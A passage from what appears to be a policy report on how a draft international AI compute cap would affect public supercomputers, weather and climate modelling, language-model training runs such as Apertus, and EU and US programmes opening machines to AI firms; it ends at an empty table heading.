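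Five days ahead, the model's predicted storm centre was off by 230 km on average, compared with 335 km for GenCast and 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. The ECMWF ensemble's average error reaches 230 km at about 3.75 days, so the learned model gives about 30 hours' more warning with the same accuracy. Three days ahead, its average error in maximum wind speed was 3.75 knots smaller than that of HAFS, the specialised US hurricane model.

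The trial considerably weakens one reason for buying larger machines, at least for hurricanes. That reason is forecasters' long-held belief that predicting a storm's strength requires a fine grid. HAFS simulates storms on a very fine grid, while WeatherNext Cyclones uses cells about 28 km wide.

Live forecasts agree with the trial's results. The US National Hurricane Center has used the model in its official forecasts since 2025. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that by early September 2026 it had predicted that year's storm tracks better than any other public model and the center's own forecasts. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, describes how conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle.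 Isaias is only one storm, but two seasons of live forecasts are strong evidence because nobody could have tuned the model to storms that had not yet happened.

Physics-based models still improve hurricane forecasts. The hurricane centre averages several models into a consensus forecast, and for wind speed at long lead times the conventional consensus beat WeatherNext Cyclones. In the best mixture of the two that Alet and colleagues found, WeatherNext Cyclones had 42 per cent of the weight for wind speed, 75 per cent for latitude and 89 per cent for longitude. On average, the mixture beat the conventional consensus by 28 per cent on track and 6 per cent on wind speed. A hurricane centre that gave up its physics-based models would therefore lose some accuracy on wind speed, and less on track.

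Other learned models predict storm strength less accurately. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) write in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction* that such models persistently underestimate it. ECMWF has developed a correction for AIFS, and *AIFS-TC* (2026) describes the corrected forecasts as competitive with the best operational ones.

### Record-breaking weather

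A model trained on past weather might fail when it has to forecast something unlike that weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested this on three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. For every place and calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and strongest wind between 1979 and 2017. They collected every case from 2020 that broke one of these records. There were 162,751 heat records, but they came from far fewer heatwaves, since each heatwave covers many grid points.

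Two of the three learned models predicted temperature better than HRES on ordinary days, but HRES was more accurate than all three for record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The learned models' errors also grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions were capped. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models have trouble extrapolating and that nobody should rely on them alone for warnings.

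Two studies from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. Both point out that the three learned models forecast averages, while HRES is a single simulation that can reach an extreme. In the earlier example, a forecast of 35°C may be an average that already takes into account that 40°C is likely. If a tester looks only at the days that reached 40°C, the model will appear to underestimate heat, and a model that always forecasts 40°C will appear excellent. Zhang and colleagues tried to address this by also testing cases in which the forecast, rather than the observation, broke a record. HRES still performed better, but that test also compared averages with a single simulation.

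Comparing ensembles is fairer. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two learned ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and a version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. Its measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 per cent better than the ECMWF ensemble and GenCast 21 per cent better. Correcting the ECMWF ensemble statistically, as weather services usually do, improved its score by 14 per cent. Between 39 and 45 per cent of the observed records were hotter than every member of the uncorrected ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

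These scores depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Two common ECMWF datasets contain 622,799 and 795,818 heat records for the year, but share only 317,268. When Wessel and colleagues switched from one dataset to the other, the learned models lost much of their advantage and sometimes fell behind. Readings from 5,778 weather stations provide a more independent test, and WeatherNext 2 was still 10 per cent better on it at predicting records three days ahead and 19 per cent better at three and a half days.

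*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four learned ensembles with ECMWF's for the same year. For heat and cold at the level of the historical record, all four did better than ECMWF's, by 18 to 41 per cent two days ahead and by 2 to 17 per cent ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed, and a small version of GenCast was 29 per cent worse than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead.

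In forecasts of heat two days ahead, about 99 per cent of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases in which no record fell, where it gave fewer false alarms. When records did fall, it was about 3 per cent less accurate than ECMWF's ensemble. The other three models did improve on those cases. There were only 28 cases that year of heat far beyond the old record, too few to draw conclusions from.

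The claim that learned models cannot forecast unprecedented weather now looks too strong, at least for temperature, though both replies cover only 2022 and neither tests rainfall. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls an extreme that is physically possible but absent from the historical record a "gray swan". GraphCast predicted one well, the rain that flooded Dubai in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may have learned from similar storms elsewhere. If so, GraphCast could still fail to predict a storm unlike any on Earth since 1979. A centre without a physics-based forecast for comparison would have no warning of that failure.

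### How much computing the training takes

Training GraphCast took 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips about four weeks. Google gives the chip's peak 16-bit speed as 275 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the figure assumed earlier for a university group, this comes to

32 × 275 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 2.42 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 8.5 × 10^21 FLOP

Training WeatherNext Cyclones took 560 chip-days on a mixture of TPU v5p and v6e chips, whose peak speeds are 459 and 918 trillion operations a second. At the same utilisation, that is 0.9 to 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Alet and colleagues trained the model's four networks separately and do not make clear whether the 560 chip-days cover one network or all four. If they cover one, the total is 3.6 to 7.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

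Training either model took close to 10^22 FLOP, the level at which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement would begin to require approval. GraphCast would exceed that level if its utilisation was above 47 per cent, but Lam and colleagues do not report its utilisation. WeatherNext Cyclones might need approval if inspectors counted its four networks as one run, but not if they counted them separately. A modest increase in the threshold, or a rule for weather models, would remove this uncertainty for forecasters. Both models used far less compute than frontier training runs. Even at full peak speed, all four networks of WeatherNext Cyclones would have used at most 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the draft's ceiling. DeepSeek-V3 used about 350 times as much compute as GraphCast.

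Learned weather models have grown much more slowly than language models. One likely reason is that only a few decades of detailed global weather data exist. Alet and colleagues had to reduce the importance of one variable in training because their model was overfitting, or fitting peculiarities of the training data that do not recur. More chips would let a team use finer grids or test more designs, but would not extend the record of past weather.

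Centres need to retrain their models now and then. A version of GraphCast trained on data up to the end of 2020 forecast 2021 better than one whose data stopped in 2017. The 48 H100s in the earlier example could handle this retraining in about a week. Developing a new model would take much longer, because a team usually trains many versions before it finds a good one.

Running a finished model takes even less hardware. WeatherNext Cyclones produces one 15-day forecast in just under a minute on a single TPU v5p, which has about half the peak speed of an H100. Sixteen H100s, the most that could go unregistered under the draft, could probably produce 1,000 forecasts in about an hour. Ensembles that large help users whose precautions cost little compared with the possible damage. In one such case, Alet and colleagues found that 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were more valuable than 50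 made five days ahead.

If 200 weather services had 16 H100s each, they would have 3,200 in total, less than a third of the capacity of Alps and about 0.007 per cent of the world's stock. Many would not need to train a model, since Google (2026) has released WeatherNext 2 as open source.

### Why learned models still need physics

GraphCast was trained on 39 years of data from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather (called a reanalysis) that combines old observations with a modern physics-based model. Balloons, aircraft, satellites and ground stations leave large gaps, and the model fills them with values consistent with nearby measurements. ECMWF produced ERA5 with a 2016 version of its forecasting model.

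Learned models also need to know the present weather. Centres estimate it by data assimilation, which corrects a recent forecast with new observations and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Suppose the forecast for a town is 20°C with a typical error of 2 degrees, and a thermometer reads 22°C with a typical error of 1 degree. Weighting each value by one over its squared error gives

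(20 × 1/4 + 22 × 1) / (1/4 + 1) = 21.6°C

A real system does this for millions of values at once, using the physics-based model to infer, for example, unmeasured winds from a pressure reading over the Atlantic. The result, called an analysis, is the starting point for the next forecast. GraphCast and WeatherNext Cyclones both start from ECMWF's data, so Google can forecast the weather without running a physics-based model only because ECMWF runs one.

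This dependence affects quality as well as supply. Wessel and colleagues found that a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat ECMWF's ensemble when scored against ERA5, but did worst of all when scored against ECMWF's newer analysis. The model had learned ERA5's biases. If centres stopped improving their physics-based models, later learned models would probably inherit the same biases.

Researchers are trying to remove the dependence on data assimilation. Wessel and colleagues mention the first models that forecast directly from observations, and Alet and colleagues expect future progress to require such models. If they become good enough, centres may no longer need data assimilation for their daily forecasts. For now, as Lam and colleagues advise, learned models should complement traditional methods rather than replace them.

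Climate projections depend on physics for a different reason. No reanalysis contains the climate of 2080, and none of the trials above tested forecasts more than 15 days ahead. Success at forecasting next week's temperature is weak evidence that a learned model could project the climate decades from now.

### What a centre could give up

The table shows which hardware a weather or climate centre would need under a cap.

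| Work | Hardware | Under a production cap |
|---|---|---|
| Running learned forecasts | Up to about 16 H100s | Keep |
| Retraining learned models | About 50 H100s for a week | Share between centres |
| Data assimilation and physics-based forecasts | A large CPU or GPU machine | Keep, on CPUs if necessary |
| Large physics-based ensembles | Many times the computing of one forecast | Reduce where learned ensembles do better |
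| Kilometre-scale climate simulation | Thousands of accelerators | Needs an exemption or a very large CPU machine |

Most national weather services would buy CPU machines as before and add one or two accelerator servers. MeteoSwiss would have a harder choice, because its physics-based forecasts run on GPUs. Its model, ICON, also runs on CPUs, so the service could switch back, but it would probably need a larger machine and more electricity. Smaller services could use another centre's analysis of current weather and run only a learned model, as Google does, although a government might not want its storm warnings to depend on foreign data.

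Large physics-based ensembles are the best candidates for savings, but centres should not drop them yet. The evidence that learned ensembles are better is strong for temperature and cyclone tracks, weaker for wind, and missing for extreme rain. Centres also use ensembles in data assimilation, to judge how far to trust the previous forecast.

None of these trials measures how much forecast skill a centre would lose by delaying an upgrade, but a rough estimate is possible. Alet and colleagues equate their model's advantage of a day or more with about a decade of progress in conventional cyclone forecasting. One day per decade is 2.4 hours per year, so a five-year halt in that progress would reduce warning time by about 12 hours. By the same reasoning, the error in wind speed predicted three days ahead would be about 2 knots larger than without the halt.

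The loss from a delayed upgrade would probably be smaller than that, because part of the progress comes from better observations and methods, which a cap on chips would not stop. A weather service that adopted a good learned model at the same time would gain more warning of cyclones than it lost from the delay. The estimate does not apply to local downpours, for which physics-based models need fine grids, or to climate projections.

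## Records of language models trained on public supercomputers

Scientists have trained large general AI models on public supercomputers. The largest documented run, for the Swiss model Apertus, took about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly seven times the ceiling in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. It used less than two fifths of one machine's accelerators for about three months. If the US government used all of El Capitan for training, it could in theory match that run in under five days and reach 10^26 FLOP in just over two months. The largest company runs are bigger still, and no public centre has kept that many chips training at once.

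### Estimating total FLOP

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A standard rule of thumb is

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token: one multiplication and one addition to make the prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^20 FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those count.

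### Models from seven machines

The first large model was BLOOM, which a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers trained on the French machine Jean Zay in 2022. The run used 384 A100s for about three and a half months. Other centres followed, often because their governments wanted models that were good at the national language. The table applies the rule of thumb to each model.

| Model | Machine | Processors used | Parameters | Tokens | Total FLOP |
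|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | Jean Zay, France | 384 A100s | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 |
| Fugaku-LLM (2024) | Fugaku, Japan | 13,824 CPUs | 13 billion | 380 billion | 3.0 × 10^22 |
| Poro 34B (2024) | LUMI, Finland | 512 MI250Xs | 34 billion | 1 trillion | 2.0 × 10^23 |
| EuroLLM-9B (2024) | MareNostrum 5, Spain | 400 H100s | 9 billion | 4 trillion | 2.2 × 10^23 |
| Minerva 7B (2024) | Leonardo, Italy | A100s | 7 billion | 2.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
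| Lucie 7B (2025) | Jean Zay, France | H100s | 7 billion | 2.3 trillion | 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | Alps, Switzerland | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| Mula-7B-A1B (2026) | Aurora, United States | 1,536 Intel GPUs | 1.3 billion active | 4 trillion | 3.1 × 10^22 |
| Apertus 1.5 70B (2026) | Alps, Switzerland | 2,048 GH200s | 70 billion | 2 trillion more | 8.4 × 10^23 |

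Every run in the table is above the draft agreement's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP, but only the first Apertus run is above the draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Apertus 1.5, which continued from the first version, used about eight times the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

Fugaku-LLM was trained on Fugaku, which has no accelerators, so it shows that exempting CPUs from a cap would leave a way to train language models. The run was small, but LineShine is a much faster CPU machine. If LineShine could train at half the speed it reaches on the HPL-MxP benchmark, it would perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Nobody has published a test of this, and the machine may be less suited to training than to the benchmark.

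A training run can also leave most of its chips' speed unused. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) records that Lucie took 574,564 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour) over about three months. The run's utilisation, meaning the model's total FLOP divided by what the chips could have done in those GPU-hours, was about 5 per cent. Even so, the run took only about 5 per cent of the GPU-hours available in a year on Jean Zay's 1,456 H100s.

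Several centres continue to work on such models. *It's All Training* (2026), a study of language models trained entirely on synthetic text, used MareNostrum 5 and Jean Zay. Argonne National Laboratory's *AuroraGPT* describes a planned series of increasingly powerful models for science, each with more parameters or training data than the last.

The best-documented training on Aurora is by Intel, which made its chips. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, describe two small models they trained on 4 trillion tokens each and a larger one with 220 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active. They stopped training the large model after 100 billion tokens, or about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, because they only wanted to test the method. In a separate test, they trained it on 6,144 GPUs, about a tenth of the machine, and each GPU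 worked at about 90 per cent of its speed in a group of 192.

### Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which implies training compute of about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × parameters × tokens). *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed estimate of 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 used. The training text came from openly available sources in 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was not in English.

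At full scale, each of the 4,096 chips processed 723 tokens a second. At that pace, training on 15 trillion tokens would take 59 days, with the chips running at about a third of their peak 16-bit speed. Hernández-Cano and colleagues think 90 days is realistic once restarts and other overheads are included, which lowers the average to about 21 per cent of peak. A 90-day run at a steady pace would pass the draft's approval threshold in about three hours and its ceiling in about two weeks.

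The centre had to solve many problems before the run was stable. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in the Linux kernel that crashed nodes, stored files that filled GPU memory, and a compiler bug that made large jobs almost certain to fail at startup. Other users' work on the shared storage slowed the training, so the team moved its data to faster disks. Network congestion delayed control messages between nodes until engineers changed how the software sent them. Engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which built Alps, helped with the repairs.

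The Apertus team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on about 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and audio to produce Apertus 1.5, in what appears to be the largest documented run on a public scientific machine in 2026. Xu, Turki and colleagues report in *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that the run's three main stages reached between 20 and 33 per cent of peak speed and took about 1.5 million GPU-hours. The project's allocation of 9 million GPU-hours also had to cover a smaller model, experiments and later stages of training. Estimates of what a laboratory needs should therefore allow for several times the GPU-hours of the final run.

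### The trillion-parameter tests on Frontier

In late 2023, a team at Oak Ridge measured how fast Frontier could train models with 22 billion, 175 billion and 1 trillion parameters, but did not try to finish training any of them (Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues, 2023, *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*). The trillion-parameter model ran for ten iterations, each of which adjusted its parameters once. If each text sample had 2,048 tokens, the run used about 33 million tokens, out of the 20 trillion that the team suggests a full run might use.

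News reports exaggerated what the team had done. Lockwood (2024), in *A closer look at "training" a trillion-parameter model on Frontier*, objected to "sensational taglines" saying that the team had trained such a model on a fraction of the machine. Oak Ridge National Laboratory described only the "initial stages of training".

Memory was the first obstacle. Training takes at least 14 bytes per parameter, because the program must store each parameter, the direction in which to change it and a record of recent changes. A trillion parameters therefore need 14 terabytes. Each of Frontier's GPUs, which come two to an accelerator, has 64 gigabytes, so one copy of the model must be split between at least 219 GPUs. Dash and colleagues used 512 for each copy and combined three ways of dividing the work:

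- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in each layer of the model between GPUs. They must exchange results after every layer, so the team kept this within the eight GPUs of one node, where the links are fastest.
- Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different groups of GPUs, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line. The trillion-parameter model had 64 such groups.
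- Data parallelism makes several copies of the whole model and trains each on different text. The copies then combine what they have learned before the next iteration.

A pipeline wastes time while it fills and empties. For a simple pipeline with p groups that processes m pieces of text per iteration,

idle time / working time = (p − 1) / m

With 64 groups and 1,600 pieces, the GPUs' idle time is about 4 per cent of their working time, but it would be almost as long as their working time if there were only 64 pieces.

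The software was another obstacle, because its developers had written it for Nvidia's chips. The Oak Ridge team converted the code, compiled parts of it in advance when the usual method failed on AMD's platform, and worked with AMD to get versions of missing libraries. They then used a search program to try combinations of settings, and many of the trials ran out of memory.

The best settings reached 38 per cent of peak speed for the smallest of the three models, 36 per cent for the middle one and 32 per cent for the largest. Speed per GPU did not fall when the number of GPUs running the trillion-parameter model rose from 1,024 to 3,072, with proportionally more text in each iteration. At the measured speed, 3,072 GPUs, about 4 per cent of Frontier, would need 20 years to train the model on 20 trillion tokens. The whole of Frontier would need about nine and a half months if speed per GPU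 stayed the same.

It probably would not have done so with the methods of the time. All of Frontier could hold 154 copies of the model, and each would need its own text in every iteration. Dash and colleagues warn that training can fail if the model processes too much text between adjustments. The largest amount they knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 samples. Each of the 154 copies would then get 52 samples, too few to keep 64 groups busy. By the formula above, utilisation would fall from 32 to about 15 per cent, and the run would take more than a year and a half.

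This obstacle has since become smaller. DeepSeek-V3's developers used about 63 million tokens per iteration, and better pipeline schedules reduce the idle time.

### What El Capitan could do

El Capitan has 44,544 MI300As, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 981 trillion operations a second. At 40 per cent utilisation, the whole machine would do

44,544 × 981 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 1.75 × 10^19 FLOP/s

It would take about 10 minutes to reach 10^22 FLOP, 16 hours to reach 10^24 and 66 days to reach 10^26. The next table shows the same calculation for other machines. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) gives the speeds of Alps, JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo, and the other speeds are the makers' figures used earlier.

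| Machine | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 13 hours | 54 days | 9 months |
| El Capitan | 16 hours | 66 days | 11 months |
| JUPITER | 30 hours | 4 months | 20 months |
| Frontier | 46 hours | 6 months | 2.6 years |
| Alps | 65 hours | 9 months | 3.7 years |
| LUMI | 6 days | 21 months | 9 years |
| Leonardo | 7 days | 22 months | 9 years |

Aurora's times are less certain than the rest. *AERIS* (2025), a paper about a weather model trained on Aurora, gives a peak of 458 trillion operations a second for each GPU, but the times in the table are based on 839 trillion. The lower figure is probably for one of the two halves of a GPU. If it is for a whole GPU, Aurora would take almost twice as long as the table shows.

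The assumption of 40 per cent is a little optimistic for all of these machines. The Oak Ridge team got 38 per cent at best, on a small part of Frontier, and Apertus would average about 21 per cent over 90 days. At 21 per cent, El Capitan would need about four months to reach 10^26 FLOP. Training in 8-bit arithmetic could nearly halve the times on chips that support it, but Frontier's and Leonardo's chips do not.

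Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 75 times as much as Apertus took, and El Capitan would need 11 months to do it. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued, the largest runs of late 2026 took around 5 × 10^27 FLOP, for which El Capitan would need nine years. A government therefore could not catch up with the leading companies by taking over one scientific machine.

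If an agreement held those companies and everyone else to a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, a two-month training run on El Capitan would use 100 times as much compute as the largest legal run. A government could also start with a published model instead of training one from scratch, as the Apertus team did for version 1.5. El Capitan would reach the draft's limit for such further training, 10^23 FLOP, in about an hour and a half.

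A cap might also make very long runs more attractive. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer training times. A run is normally worth continuing only up to a point, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods. If a cap slowed the improvement of chips, developers would gain less by waiting.

### Obstacles at a shared centre

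Scientific centres may be badly suited to training language models. Possible obstacles are that hundreds of projects share each machine, jobs have short time limits, few staff know how to train large models, and good training text is scarce. The Swiss runs are the best evidence on all four points.

Sharing Alps with other users slowed the Apertus team but did not stop it. CSCS can move nodes between groups of users by relabeling them in its management software, and it temporarily gave the team more nodes to meet its release deadlines. During the work on version 1.5, another project needed all of Alps for about two weeks, so the team trained at night and on weekends. Interruptions like these and ordinary failures split the three main stages of the 70-billion-parameter run into 101 pieces.

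Time limits are even less of an obstacle, because a training program regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model from which it can resume. Jobs on Alps could run for at most 48 hours, so each Apertus job queued the next one and saved a checkpoint shortly before its time ran out. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a model trained across Frontier, LUMI and the Dutch machine Snellius with only ordinary users' access rights. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show that large runs could be spread over several centres in the same way.

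Staff are a more serious constraint. The first Apertus report lists a core team of 17 and several dozen contributors, besides the centre's engineers and the manufacturers' specialists. Few universities could assemble such a group, though a national weapons laboratory probably could. The next team will have an easier start because the Swiss have published their code and described the faults they found.

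A shortage of training text would probably not prevent a run of 10^26 FLOP. Research cited by Dash and colleagues suggests that a model can usefully learn from at least 20 tokens per parameter. At exactly 20, a run of 10^26 FLOP would train a model with about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens, only a fifth more text than the Swiss collected. The Swiss excluded websites whose owners objected to AI training, which a government racing to break an agreement might include.

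A model's quality depends on its training data and methods as well as on computation. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models with fully public data and methods still trail those whose developers publish only the finished parameters. In a test of how well models call other software, Apertus 1.5 70B scored 70.1 per cent, barely more than the 69.1 per cent for Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with 9 billion parameters. A laboratory without a leading company's data and training methods would probably get a weaker model from the same amount of computation.

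### If a government decided to do it

The documented runs were all open projects that had to share the machines with other users and publish what they did. A government could remove the other users, assign company engineers to the work and disregard the rights of the training text's owners, so these runs are a poor guide to the most it could achieve. They also cannot show whether any government has already done this in secret.

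The records also leave technical doubts about training on all of El Capitan, which has seven times as many accelerators as the 6,144 used in the largest test described here. Companies have trained models on clusters larger than El Capitan, so training at that scale is clearly possible, but they mostly used Nvidia chips and networks built for AI. El Capitan's owners would also have to stop simulating warheads on it for months, and they may not be willing to.

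The US government wants very large models for science. A Department of Energy fact sheet lists training models with hundreds of billions to a trillion parameters among the department's aims. In August 2026, the department was taking applications from organisations that wanted to help train Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. According to the Genesis Mission, the department's AI programme, the developer is Arcee, whose largest earlier model has 400 billion parameters. Arcee describes the new model as trillion-parameter-class but says that it secured the computing itself, so the project isn't evidence that the government's own supercomputers can train a model of that size.

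Preparation may matter more than the length of the training run. El Capitan could reach 10^25 FLOP in about a week, but the Apertus team spent months making Alps stable, and again spent most of the first weeks of version 1.5 on software problems. A government that left an agreement would lose much of its head start to similar repairs unless a laboratory had already made most of them during years of training permitted models on the same machine.

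## Programmes opening public supercomputers to AI companies

Exempting supercomputers from the cap by owner would be a simple way to protect public science such as climate modelling, but it would also cover machines used by start-ups and paying customers. Many public supercomputers still do little besides public science. However, since 2024 the European Union has been buying supercomputers mainly for AI and giving start-ups free time on them, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory now sells half the time on its newest machine.

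### How scientists get time

Scientists get time on Frontier and Aurora mainly through INCITE, a Department of Energy programme. INCITE awards up to 60 per cent of the available time on both machines, according to the *INCITE 2027 Call for Proposals* (2026) from OLCF, the Oak Ridge centre that operates Frontier. This time is measured in node-hours, where one node-hour is the use of one node for one hour.

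Research teams compete for this time in a yearly call. Reviewers judge a proposal's scientific merit and whether the team's software is ready for such a large machine, according to a Teknovation.biz report on an earlier round. INCITE's *Call for Proposals* gives an expected award size of 500,000 to 2 million node-hours, and teams that want more must explain why. Two million node-hours is about 2 per cent of Frontier's yearly capacity. Under INCITE's *Proposal Renewal Instructions*, a team with a multiyear award must apply again for each further year and needs a new proposal to continue after the award ends.

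The department's shared research facilities generally charge nothing for work that users intend to publish, and the full cost for work they keep private. Companies can also apply to INCITE, so public machines were never closed to them, but they have to compete on scientific merit.

These awards are large by the standards of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement. A Frontier node has four accelerators, so at 40 per cent utilisation an award of 2 million node-hours would allow

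2 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 4 × 383 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

which is over four times the draft's ceiling for training. Even 500,000 node-hours would slightly exceed it. This doesn't matter for a simulation, but INCITE also accepts AI projects. The Crivelli Group's *Innovative and Novel Computational Impact on Theory and Experiment (INCITE) Program* records an award of 200,000 Frontier node-hours to develop clinical language models for public health surveillance. A single training run that used all of it would take about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, enough to need inspectors' approval under the draft. INCITE's reviewers have no reason to object to a run's size. The programme exists for work that needs the largest machines, so a big training run is, if anything, a point in a proposal's favour.

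Some new machines are still built for academic researchers. One is Horizon at the University of Texas at Austin, which the US National Science Foundation funded for leading researchers (Yarbrough 2026, *Horizon Opens to Early Users*). Horizon opened to its first users in November 2026, and the university advertises its AI capabilities as well as its speed.

### Europe's AI Factories

The European change began with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), which took effect on 9 July 2024. It gave EuroHPC JU, the EU's joint supercomputing body, the new task of setting up AI Factories. An AI Factory consists of a supercomputer suited to AI, a data centre and staff who help users. According to EuroHPC JU (2024), it is meant for start-ups, other companies, universities and public bodies that want to train AI models in Europe. According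 to a Council statement republished by IEU Monitoring (2024), the EU offers to pay up to half the cost of buying such a supercomputer and up to half the cost of running it, and the machines will mainly be used to develop and test AI.

EuroHPC JU selected six more sites in October 2025, bringing the total to 19. Some use existing machines, such as JUPITER. *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) lists ten sites still waiting for new machines in January 2026. One of the larger orders since then is for LUMI-AI, the successor to Finland's LUMI. *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the contract went to Bull, a manufacturer that the French government had recently renationalised.

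EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025) lists three sizes of grant for companies seeking computing time. The last column converts the largest grant into training computation, assuming chips as fast as an H100 at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Route | GPU-hours | Longest period | Time to decide | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 5,000 | 3 months | 2 working days | 7 × 10^21 |
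| Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 | 3 months | 4 working days | 7 × 10^22 |
| Large Scale | 50,000 to 2.4 million | 12 months | 2 weeks after the closing date | 3.4 × 10^24 |

A Playground grant is slightly too small to reach the draft agreement's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Any Fast Lane grant could exceed it, so a start-up could obtain in under a week enough computing time for a run that would need approval. The largest grant would allow a run more than three times the draft's ceiling, or about half the size of the run that produced the Swiss model Apertus.

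The smaller grants involve little scrutiny of the work. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access* describes a first-come, first-served system in which staff check only whether the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. Peer review for EuroHPC's largest scientific allocations takes six months, according to Pelegrin (2026). Those allocations are much bigger than a Playground grant, so some difference is reasonable, but a climate group may wait months for time on a machine that a start-up can use within days.

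Access depends mostly on who the applicant is. Companies must be based in the EU or an associated country. Start-ups and other small AI firms get free time for "innovation purposes", and EuroHPC JU (2025) gives priority to winners of certain EU innovation awards and exempts them from evaluation. Larger firms may have to pay, according to the grant-listing site Granted AI. Industrial users together can get up to 30 per cent of EuroHPC's share of a machine's time. EuroHPC JU paid for half of JUPITER, so if its share of the time is also half, companies can get at most 15 per cent of the machine's total time this way.

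But that limit does not cover every company. EuroHPC has a separate call for AI in science. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* lists industry among the eligible applicants, so an inspector could not assume that everyone admitted through that call was a scientist.

Britain has also built a public supercomputer mainly for AI. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, is the largest part of the government's AI Research Resource, a national pool of computing for AI research. An exemption for university machines would cover Isambard-AI.

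### Gigafactories

The EU next plans far larger sites, called AI gigafactories. Pelegrin describes them as having more than 100,000 advanced AI processors each, for developing, training and running AI models. EU governments amended the EuroHPC regulation again in January 2026 to allow for them, and bidding for up to seven sites opened in July. The EU appears to still be choosing the winners.

Most of the money has also not yet been committed. Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* reports that the EU hopes to raise over €10 billion from public budgets, including those of member states, and perhaps €20 billion more from private investors. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, puts the amount committed so far at about €1 billion.

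If all seven gigafactories were built with 100,000 chips each of the B200's generation, they would hold about 1.75 million H100-equivalents. That is more than all the world's public machines probably hold today, and two thirds of a year's production under a cap that cut the latest output by 90 per cent. Private investors would pay about two thirds of the cost, so it would be hard to argue that gigafactories are public laboratories. But they are a EuroHPC programme, and a European negotiator could ask for them to go on the same list as JUPITER.

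### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 and put the Department of Energy in charge. It aims to speed up research by combining AI with the department's supercomputers. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) reports that its consortium has more than 340 members, including 157 private companies and 142 universities. In July 2026 the department named the first 278 projects it would fund, and the White House put federal commitments at more than $5 billion. The programme's goals include running the power grid better, finding the causes of chronic disease and designing weapons systems faster, so "science" only loosely describes the work its machines will do.

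The department has announced four large machines in connection with this programme.

| Machine | Laboratory | Accelerators | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
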